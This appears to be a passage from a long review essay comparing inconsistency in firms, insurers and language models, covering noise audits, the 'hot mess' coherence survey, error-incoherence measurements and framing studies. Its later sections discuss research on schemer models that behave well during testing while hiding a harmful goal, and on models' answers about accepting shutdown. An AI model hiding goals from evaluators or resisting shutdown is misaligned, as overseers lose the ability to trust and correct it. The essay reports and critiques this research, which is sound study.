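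Most of the finding probably holds despite this objection. Heinzerling herself reports that over half of the possible gain was in medicine and only about 5 percent in toxin control. However, imaginary money from toxin control could have paid for some of the gain in medicine. Tengs's figures can be used to put a rough limit on that amount. The 139 government regulations in her study, which should include all the environmental measures, accounted for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion, or 19 percent. Even if all of that was imaginary, an efficient budget funds the most cost-effective measures first, so cutting it by 19 percent would lose at most 19 percent of its benefit. The remaining money could still save at least 994,000 years of life, about two-thirds more than the 592,000.

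Other objections are harder to quantify. The study included some measures more than once, with very different cost estimates, and the phosphorus controls appeared five times. It also counted only deaths, so it ignored nonfatal illnesses and damage to wildlife. A government that cares about rivers as well as people can reasonably pay more per life for a rule that protects both. Tengs answered that many medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too, and Heinzerling agreed, though she still thought the omission hurt environmental rules more. But concern for these other benefits doesn't explain why, by the experts' estimate, a fifth of pregnant smokers received no advice to quit, since that advice saves more money than it costs and helps both mother and child.

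The study is also imperfect evidence about organizations, because the United States has no single official like Robert who could take money from a phosphorus plant and give it to a maternity ward. Doctors, school districts, factory owners and federal agencies make decisions separately. Some of the loss comes from this separation, and each decision-maker could be consistent on its own terms. The regulations are closer to the choices of one organization because they are all federal. Tengs estimated that the same $4.11 billion could have saved 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. But Heinzerling's objection damages this estimate most, because at least 79 of the 139 regulations never took effect.

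### One discount rate for every division

Companies provide cleaner cases, because a single management controls the money. A common inconsistency concerns the discount rate, the yearly return a firm requires when it compares future money with money now. Investors demand a higher return from riskier businesses, so a firm with a safe division and a risky one should use a different rate for each. Many firms instead use one rate throughout, their weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the average return investors require from the firm as a whole.

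Suppose investors require 6 percent from the safe division and 12 percent from the risky one, and the firm uses 9 percent for both. Each division proposes a project that costs $100 now and pays out in a year:

| Division | Expected payment | Value today at its own rate | Value today at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $108 | 108 / 1.06 = $101.89 | 108 / 1.09 = $99.08 |
| Risky | $110 | 110 / 1.12 = $98.21 | 110 / 1.09 = $100.92 |

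The firm rejects the safe project, which would have gained its owners $1.89, and accepts the risky one, which loses them $1.79.

Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *The WACC Fallacy*, tested whether conglomerates make this mistake. They found that a division tended to receive more investment the riskier it was relative to the rest of its firm, as one would expect if firms apply a single discount rate. They estimated the loss using acquisitions, since a safe firm that judges a risky target by its own low rate will pay too much for it. When the target was riskier than the buyer, the buyer's stock return at the announcement was 0.8 percentage points lower. For a buyer worth $5 billion, this is $40 million on one deal.

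The estimate depends on investors judging the deal correctly within days, and investors may dislike such acquisitions for other reasons. It also leaves out the safe projects that firms turn down every year, because those decisions don't show up as separate events in the stock price.

A firm that uses a single discount rate ranks all its projects consistently, as Intel did with its capacity rule. It is inconsistent only with respect to its owners' interests, because it requires a dollar of value from one division and accepts less from another.

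### Two underwriters and the same client

Two underwriters at the same insurance company should charge about the same premium for the same client, but few companies check whether they do. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield, Gandhi and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple way to check, called a noise audit. Managers prepare realistic cases, and employees who normally handle such work each assess them alone. The measure is the difference between two employees' figures as a percentage of the average of the two, so premiums of $8,000 and $12,000 differ by 40 percent.

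Executives at two financial companies expected differences of 5 to 10 percent. The audits found average differences of 48 percent at one and 60 percent at the other, and experienced employees disagreed about as much as everyone else. A later book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, also called *Noise* (2021), reports that executives at an insurance company expected a difference of about 10 percent between underwriters, but the median difference was 55 percent.

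High and low quotes don't cancel out when clients can go elsewhere. Suppose a fair premium is $10,000 and underwriters quote $8,000 and $12,000 equally often. The average quote is right, but clients who hear $12,000 will tend to buy from a competitor, so the company sells mostly at $8,000 and loses $2,000 each time. One executive at the insurer estimated that such errors cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That figure is a guess, but the audit does show that the underwriters disagreed.

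### What averaging can fix

The conglomerates' inconsistency is systematic. Everyone applies the same wrong rule, a single discount rate, so the error is the same whoever makes the decision. At the insurer, the inconsistency is random, because the answer depends on which underwriter picks up the file. Hägele and colleagues divide language models' errors in the same way, into bias and variance.

Averaging reduces only the random part. If n underwriters price a case independently and the company uses their average, the expected squared error is:

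Error = bias² + variance / n

Suppose the company's underwriters charge $1,000 too much on average, and individual quotes have a standard deviation of $4,000 around that average. The typical error, meaning the square root of the formula, falls as follows:

| Underwriters averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | $4,123 |
| 4 | $2,236 |
| 16 | $1,414 |

The error never falls below $1,000, however many underwriters the company adds. Averaging also helps less if the underwriters consult one another or learned from the same manager, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. It would not help the conglomerate at all, because a hundred managers who all use 9 percent would all reject the safe project.

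Sixteen underwriters per client would be expensive, and a company can remove the disagreement more cheaply by giving everyone a formula. The danger is that this may replace a random error with a systematic one. How much damage a wrong rule does compared with having no rule depends on the case. Tengs's report for the NCPA contains a small example, in which she took ten programs that together cost $210 million a year and calculated what the same money would achieve under four different rules:

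| How to spend the $210 million | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Programs that save the most years first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest programs first | 8,367 |
| Programs that affect the most people first | 8,999 |
| Most cost-effective programs first | 9,325 |

Three of these rules are wrong if the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, yet each saves at least 9 percent more than the existing pattern. But all four rules happen to fund advice to quit for every pregnant smoker, which alone adds about 1,300 years of life to the existing pattern. Without that program, the three wrong rules might have saved fewer years than the existing pattern. A consistent but wrong rule helps when it happens to favor the best options, and otherwise it misdirects money more reliably than chance would.

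### Why the losses go unnoticed

The organizations functioned despite these inconsistencies. The insurer sold policies and paid claims, the conglomerates could afford to buy other companies, and American life-saving programs saved hundreds of thousands of years of life annually. This is good evidence that an organization can be capable without choosing consistently, and equally good evidence that the inconsistency was wasteful. Even the reduced estimate for life-saving, if it is right, implies that a more consistent allocation of the same money would have saved two-thirds more years of life.

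Unlike the subjects in the arbitrage experiments, an insurer doesn't see the same loss recur. Each client normally sees one underwriter, so nobody at the company learns what a different underwriter would have charged. Losing a client over a high quote looks like ordinary competition, and a loss on an underpriced policy looks like bad luck. The life-saving programs cost about $36,000 per year of life on average, which seems reasonable, but the average doesn't show that some cost $236 and others millions.

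Competition is also slow to remove such losses if rivals make similar mistakes. An insurer whose underwriters disagree by 55 percent can stay profitable as long as other insurers are about as erratic, and it may raise all its premiums a little to cover the losses without knowing why it needs to. But it would be in trouble if a rival learned to price the same risks consistently, because that rival could take the clients it overcharges and leave it with the ones it undercharges.

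## A survey ranking animals, people, firms and models, and the measurements that followed

The evidence discussed so far compares people with people and firms with firms. In March 2023 Sohl-Dickstein tried to put animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models on one scale. He conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. All had a doctorate or were working toward one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

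Four participants each listed one kind of entity: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. Five scientists ranked the resulting 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the rankers had also written a list. Sohl-Dickstein told none of the participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the entities before sending them out.

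Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, reprint the questions. The first group answered "How intelligent is this entity?", with a note that this meant its capability and not how effectively it used its intelligence. The second group answered a single question that Sohl-Dickstein phrased in three ways, hoping to make it clearer:

- how well one can explain the entity's behavior as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"
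- how well its behavior fits "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"
- to what degree it is not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"

Among living creatures, among organizations and among models, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that the other group ranked as less coherent. But at the same judged intelligence, models were ranked far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because extra intelligence survives only in animals that use it. He also warns against comparing across categories, because at least one scientist ranked every organization as smarter than every individual person on the grounds that organizations are made of people.

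The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein writes that this disagreement should make people suspicious of what the question measured, although the trend was still larger than the error bars on the average ranks. He calls the survey a pilot, with a small and homogeneous group of raters. He also says that people may call behavior incoherent when they fail to understand it. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but harder for us to understand. The trend may also reverse at some level of intelligence, if very capable agents use their intelligence to make themselves more coherent.

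### What the raters may have been ranking

One commenter pointed out that the coherence question mixes two things. The first two phrasings suggest an agent with a simple, well-defined goal, while the last is about whether the agent's parts work against one another. A thermostat outranks Google on the first two because "keep the room at 68 degrees" accounts for everything it does, whereas Google has many loosely related aims, though it may pursue them skillfully. If the raters were mostly judging simplicity, their rankings show only the undisputed point that smarter things do a wider variety of things.

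Simple behavior can also look more purposeful than it is. Another commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is thirsty, but people may still judge it more coherent than a rat because a short description covers most of what an oak does.

The list of organizations has a separate problem because people can only list organizations they have heard of. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated, so that out of 400 organizations, 100 are both intelligent and coherent, 100 are only intelligent, 100 are only coherent and 100 are neither. If the last 100 never become well known, the list will come from the other 300. Among those, half of the intelligent organizations are coherent, compared with all of the unintelligent ones. A rater who judged every organization correctly would find a negative relationship that doesn't exist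 among organizations in general. This can't easily explain the result for animals and plants, since people don't list them because of their success.

These objections concern whether the trend is real. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* endorses a different objection, made in 2023 by the pseudonymous writer gwern, that would apply even if the trend were real. Gwern's example is that people are much less coherent than amoebas but constantly kill them, usually without noticing, by washing their hands or pouring bleach down a drain. A less coherent agent can therefore be more dangerous if it is far more capable. The trend would be reassuring only if coherence fell quickly enough to offset the growth in power, and rankings can't show how quickly it falls. Gwern adds that estimates of an agent's power may already include the effect of its incoherence. For example, a model's test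 score already reflects any mistakes its incoherence caused.

Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for part of this by treating an agent's effectiveness as its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. One reply used the same formula to argue that training and competition will favor effective systems, because developers want systems that get things done. Intelligent but scattered systems will then lose out to intelligent and organized ones. This is a reason to expect more coherence than the survey suggests, at least of the kind that makes an agent useful.

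The survey is therefore better evidence about how 11 scientists understood two words than about agents. Sohl-Dickstein wanted future work to replace opinions with measurements. He suggested checking how much a model's performance varies with small changes to the task or with the random seed, the number that starts off its random choices.

### Measuring how models fail

Hägele and colleagues published such measurements in January 2026. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question to find its error incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias.

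These terms have a simple meaning for a test that a model either passes or fails. If the model passes a fraction p of the time, then:

Error = 1 − p

Squared bias = (1 − p)²

Variance = p × (1 − p)

The squared bias is the chance that two separate runs both fail, and the variance is the chance that the first fails and the second passes. If the first run fails a test, error incoherence is therefore the chance that a second run passes it. This also holds for the average over many tests.

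This makes it easier to see why a better model can have a higher score. Suppose a company replaces one model with another, and their errors are as follows:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 |
| New model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75 |

The new model fails a fifth as often as the old one, and both its consistent and inconsistent failures have become rarer. Its error incoherence has tripled because the consistent failures fell faster. The new model is less erratic than the old one, but someone told only that it was "more incoherent" would probably think the opposite.

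Multiple-choice questions need a different formula, because a model can be wrong in several ways. Hägele and colleagues had the leading commercial models give a probability for each answer, and measured distances between sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when the two sets are identical:

Error = D(y, m) + average of D(m, f)

Here y is the distribution that puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the model's prediction in one run, and m is a kind of average of its predictions over all runs. The distance from the right answer to the average prediction corresponds to squared bias, and the typical distance from the average to a single run's prediction is the variance. Another common way of scoring predictions gave similar results.

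The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They answered difficult science questions from GPQA, and some also answered general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In SWE-bench they tried to fix real software, and unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) determined whether they succeeded. They also answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being switched off. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues varied the sample questions shown beforehand as well as the random seed, so the variance there includes sensitivity to context that shouldn't matter.

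### Longer reasoning and scattered failures

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them. The clearest finding is that error incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. In SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the model took. In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected in almost every run.

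On pass-or-fail tests, greater difficulty can lower error incoherence. If a test is so hard that a model nearly always fails it, a second attempt will nearly always fail too, and error incoherence will be close to zero. Some readers found the result obvious, reasoning that models make more mistakes on harder tasks and that mistakes are random, but difficulty alone could have produced the opposite trend. In SWE-bench, the finding means that on longer tasks, a larger share of the failures would have gone away if the model had tried again.

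Hägele and colleagues also compared runs that took longer than the median for a question with shorter runs on the same question. The longer runs had about the same accuracy but much higher error incoherence. To see how this can happen, suppose a programming task has four unit tests. A model always fails the same test in its short runs, and fails one of the four at random in its long runs. It passes three-quarters of the tests either way, but its error incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.75 for the long ones.

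This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't establish that long reasoning causes scattered answers. One critic proposed that for many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support nearly any of them. The scatter would then come from the question, not from anything peculiar to the model. Or a model that gets lost may both reason for longer and answer more erratically.

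Another experiment also suggests that longer reasoning does not in itself make errors more incoherent. Developers can set a "reasoning budget" that makes a model think for longer, and a bigger budget slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a bigger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes.

### Larger models and averaged answers

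The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their error incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error incoherence fell with size on four of the five question groups and rose slightly on the hardest. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it did not rise even on the hardest. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

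Averaging several answers lowers error incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while the bias stayed the same, as would happen if an insurer averaged its underwriters' quotes. For the new model in the table, averaging three answers would cut the variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and error incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5.

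This remedy works better for questions than for actions because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent in the real world usually can't return to its starting point. A model can answer an exam question 32 times and average the results, but if it deletes a customer's records on the first attempt, further attempts won't restore them.

### Training models to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of their own to imitate an optimizer, a program that keeps moving toward one fixed goal. The goal was the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface:

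f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A is a grid of numbers that sets the shape of the bowl. The researchers made the bowl curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the descent harder. An ordinary program moved downhill from each of 20,000 random positions, taking 4,096 equal steps each time. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written as digits.

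Each model then had to walk by itself. It predicted a step, moved, and predicted again from where it had landed, for 2,048 steps. Small early mistakes could therefore lead it into places from which it made further mistakes. (The models always chose the most likely digit, so the variance here comes from the different starting points and not from chance.)

Larger models finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias and variance both shrank, but bias shrank much faster, so error incoherence increased with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

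*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the small models missed the target because they lacked ability, rather than because they were pursuing a different one. In the comments, Sohl-Dickstein defended extrapolating from such experiments, arguing that trends in toy systems have often carried over to large models. He said he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

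He may be right about trends in general, but this experiment doesn't test the case people worry about, in which several goals would produce the same good behavior in training and developers can't tell which one the model has learned. The training data here contained only the right goal, so no model had a chance to learn a wrong one.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit when they divide bias into two parts:

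Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

The first part is how far the model's average behavior departs from its training objective. The second is how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it will come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because a better model follows the wrong objective more closely and with less variance. In the paperclip story, which Sohl-Dickstein started from, the system pursues exactly the objective its owner gave it, so these measurements give no reason to worry less about that case.

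### The dispute over what the measure means

The paper and an accompanying blog post concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. In the post's example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Critics responded in February 2026.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so its error incoherence is close to 1, but it hardly ever makes an error. The post asks why anyone should conclude that such a model won't pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a much better position to be in, because any goal the model had not been trained to pursue would probably vary between copies and over time.

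The critic has the better argument here, because Sohl-Dickstein's reply assumes that errors on tests reveal a model's goals. That may not be true of a deceptive schemer, a model that hides a harmful goal until it can act on it. Sohl-Dickstein says that a schemer's failures would count as bias, since it would consistently bring about something its developers did not want. This is correct when the schemer acts on its goal, but during testing it behaves well on purpose, and its few errors would be ordinary slips, which may well be random.

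A commenter, David Johnston, gave a more careful defense. He argued that if a model were very good at reaching goals but had learned the wrong one, its failures should be consistent, because it would take the best route to that goal every time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that capable models don't work this way. But Johnston thinks a well-calibrated summary would call the results "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. That seems about right, since the tests had models answer exam questions and fix software, where a hidden goal would be unlikely to show.

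The two sides also disagreed about model size. The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", while the critic wrote that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three main comparisons show incoherence increasing with intelligence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the downhill walkers. Only the third measures language models, and its results are mixed. The critic's reading is closer to the evidence on language models, though neither side's reading supports a general rule.

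Another exchange concerned why anyone should expect incoherence. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is by nature a dynamical system, meaning a system whose state changes step by step according to a rule, and that almost no possible dynamical systems pursue a fixed objective. The critic replied, quoting a language model, that almost none produce grammatical English either. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. But developers did succeed in training models to write grammatically, so the argument gives no particular reason to think that the steady pursuit of a goal will be harder to train than grammar.

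The critic also argued that developers will not neglect coherence, since the leading companies are trying to build systems that reliably solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are working to reduce the total number of errors, not to change the mix of consistent and inconsistent ones. Both can be right, because an agent could complete longer and longer tasks while a growing share of its remaining failures was random.

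In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a good opponent is to choose at random, and a commenter noted that a perfect player would seem highly incoherent by this measure. The experiments avoid this problem because each main test has a defined target. But many tasks people want a capable agent to do, such as negotiating a contract or writing a story, have no single right answer, and the researchers could not define bias for them.

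One of the researchers eventually conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single run are related to one another. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post and called parts of it sloppy. The abstract that Hägele and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still uses "incoherence", but later versions of the paper use "error-incoherence". Their revised blog post reports "an inconsistent relationship" between intelligence and error incoherence.

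The new name matters because the measure captures none of the meanings of coherence that the argument about people and firms depends on. A model could always pick the sure program when a question describes lives saved and always pick the gamble when it describes deaths. Its answer to each wording would never change, so it would have no variance, but it would lack consistency of choice in the same way Tversky and Kahneman's students did.

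### Later work on agents

Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, and their main models came out in the first half of that year, so newer ones may fail differently. Some later work on agents partly supports their findings. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports on repeated runs by 11 families of leading models. Successful runs on a task tend to use tools in a similar way, whichever model is used, and capable agents often fail by drifting away from this usual path. The drift is gradual and does not come from a single early mistake. This conclusion assumes that the random differences between runs are unrelated to anything else that affects success.

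The same study separates tasks by how often a given model completes them. On tasks that a model always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path, which suggests that it lacked the ability. Its path varied most on tasks where it sometimes succeeded. This fits the finding that many failures of capable agents would disappear on a second attempt. However, the study measures departures from a path instead of shares of error, so it doesn't directly test error incoherence.

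*Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a different measure, the variance of success across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. It predicts that this ratio will be well above 1 for all models. It also considers a simple model in which an agent has the same small chance ε of failing at every step, so that its chance of completing T steps is (1 − ε)ᵀ. If ε is 1 percent, the results are:

| Steps | Chance of success | Variance between runs |
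|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

The variance rises at first and then almost vanishes, because the agent nearly always fails the longest tasks. Error incoherence for a pass-or-fail task equals the chance of success, so it would fall steadily from 0.90 to 0.007 as tasks get longer. Hägele and colleagues found that it rises with length, so independent slips at a constant rate can't account for their result.

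*Beyond pass@1* suggests that an agent's errors come in clusters, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. Some runs of a long task would then go well throughout, while others would go wrong and never recover. If agents do fail this way, one good run is weak assurance that the next will go well, and a user who can't repeat the task needs some way to notice the confusion as it happens.

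## Language models given the tests that people fail

Researchers have tested whether language models give matching answers to questions that mean the same thing, using the tests that people fail.

### Budget choices

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo a version of the budget task that the Dutch panel did. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at varying exchange rates. The researchers ran this 25-round set 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, and also gave the tasks to 347 Americans.

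With the original instructions, the model's GARP scores were close to the maximum of 1 and higher than people's on all four tasks. Chen and colleagues then rewrote the exchange rates, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves every budget the same. In another version, the model picked from a list of 11 ways to divide the points. Both changes lowered its average scores:

| Goods | People | GPT | GPT, rates rewritten | GPT, list of 11 |
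|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lottery payoffs | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores fell too, but by less.

The model may have earned its near-perfect scores with a single rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues fitted a two-parameter utility function to the choices in each task, and both of the model's parameters were always between 0.46 and 0.52. Values of 0.5 describe a chooser that divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys three units of one good or one unit of the other, such a chooser puts 75 points into the first good and 25 into the second, whether the goods are lottery payoffs or meat and tomatoes. This rule satisfies GARP exactly. It also uses the exchange rates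 in the form the original instructions gave them, which may be why the model's scores fell so much when the rates were rewritten. People's parameters varied much more between tasks. They gave their own money far more weight than a stranger's, for example, while the model treated the two almost equally.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so its scores are no guide to how consistently current models divide a budget.

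### One problem in two wordings

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested framing in newer models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using four problems modeled on the disease problem. One was about a disease, and the others put a reserve fund, municipal equipment or woodland at risk. Each offered a choice between a sure option and a gamble. Every model saw each wording of each problem 30 times, always in a new conversation, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first.

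In another condition, the models could first read up to four short notes about the options, on matters such as cost and timing. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the sure option, and the gap between the wordings in percentage points (calculated before rounding):

| Model | Sure option, gains | Sure option, losses | Gap | Gap with four notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
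| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |

The models switched in the same direction as people, but usually more often. Four of the six gaps exceed the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found among students, and all but Gemini's exceed the gap in the large replication. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students, whose gap was 19 points when they had read at most one note. This comparison is rough because the students saw gains and losses in different problems.

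The notes seem to help most models, but the improvement is hard to interpret because most of the notes counted against the gamble. They gave a model reason to take the sure option under either wording, which would narrow the gap between the two wordings even if the wording still influenced the model as much as before.

Models that reason before answering do better on gambles than conversational models do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes its average payoff. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, and hardly depended on the order of the options or on whether the gambles involved gains or losses. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku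 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5, and whether the gambles involved gains or losses affected their choices more than it affected people's. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to matter more than size, since the ordinary version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved like the conversational models and the mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models.

The formula that Ge and colleagues use scores a chooser as perfectly consistent only if it switches to the other option when gains become losses. An agent that maximizes its average payoff does this, but a cautious person can take the safer option both times without contradicting themselves. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may therefore come from having the only attitude to risk that the formula scores as consistent.

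Reasoning gives less protection when a model has to give advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about medicine, money, careers and legal rights, each with several probabilities of success. They described the same odds as, for example, a 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of not succeeding, and asked seven models whether to go ahead. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The answer changed with the wording in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons:

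| Model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

GPT-5 changed its answer between the two wordings slightly more often than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini, so weaker models do not always do worse. Reasoning helps with gambles but not here, probably because a model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, which is the same in either wording. No calculation settles whether someone should accept a risky job, so the wording can affect the answer more.

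Only 0.63 percent of answers switched between "yes" and "no". About 92 percent of the changes were a step toward caution under the loss wording, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Zhang and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether human advisers would change their answers as often.

They also repeated part of the experiment with three of the models. Answers to the same wording differed in 7 percent of comparisons, and answers to different wordings in 34 percent. Error incoherence would therefore miss most of this inconsistency. The rate for different wordings fell to 6.7 percent when the question stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, but only to 22.8 percent when the models were told to look past the wording. A hospital that wants consistent advice from a model could therefore give it both figures, as it could for its doctors.

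### Choices, prices and utilities

Researchers seem to have neglected to test models for preference reversals, although *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reviews decades of experiments that compare people's choices with their valuations. The closest work on models, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), examines models that turn a person's description of their tastes into numbers. A reasoning model might well avoid reversals, because it can calculate each bet's average value and price it accordingly, but this is a guess.

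There is far more evidence on whether a model's choices fit a single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked ten times and averaged the results over both orders of the options.

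To fit a utility function, they assumed that a model's valuation of each outcome varies around an average. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found the averages and variances that best matched the observed choices, then checked how well these predicted choices left out of the fitting.

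The predictions became more accurate as models grew. Circular preferences became rarer, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random answers would produce them 25 percent of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the held-out choices on average.

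This is the best evidence that more capable models choose more consistently, and it counts against Sohl-Dickstein's conjecture that intelligence makes agents less coherent. But many of the comparisons are easy. For example, a model doesn't need finely tuned values to rank an asteroid that devastates the Earth below a kayak. Consistency is worse when the options are harder to tell apart. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged pairs of long answers to the same question, and their preferences were circular in 4.7 percent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

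Larger models also came closer to people in how they discount the future. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of up to five years. The larger the model, the better its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, which describes someone who is very impatient about the next few months but much less so about later ones. Since one option was always available immediately, the experiment doesn't show whether the models' choices would change as a payment approached.

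### Order, format and indifference

Other researchers doubt that these answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. All five models changed some of their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in the surveys.

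Mazeika and colleagues average a model's choices over both orders of the options, which can hide inconsistency caused by the order. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option. If a model does this when offered a kayak and a horse in both orders, it picks each half the time, and the average makes it look indifferent between them. A person who did the same would fail a test of consistency. The bias seems to shrink in more capable models. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias toward the first option, and GPT-4o had little or none.

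Mazeika and colleagues also found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, typing errors, different labels for the options and different phrasings of the question. This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' findings, because a long ranking of outcomes can stay much the same while many close choices flip. The checks by Mazeika and colleagues changed the wording of the question but not of the outcomes, so they don't test whether a model values "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" equally.

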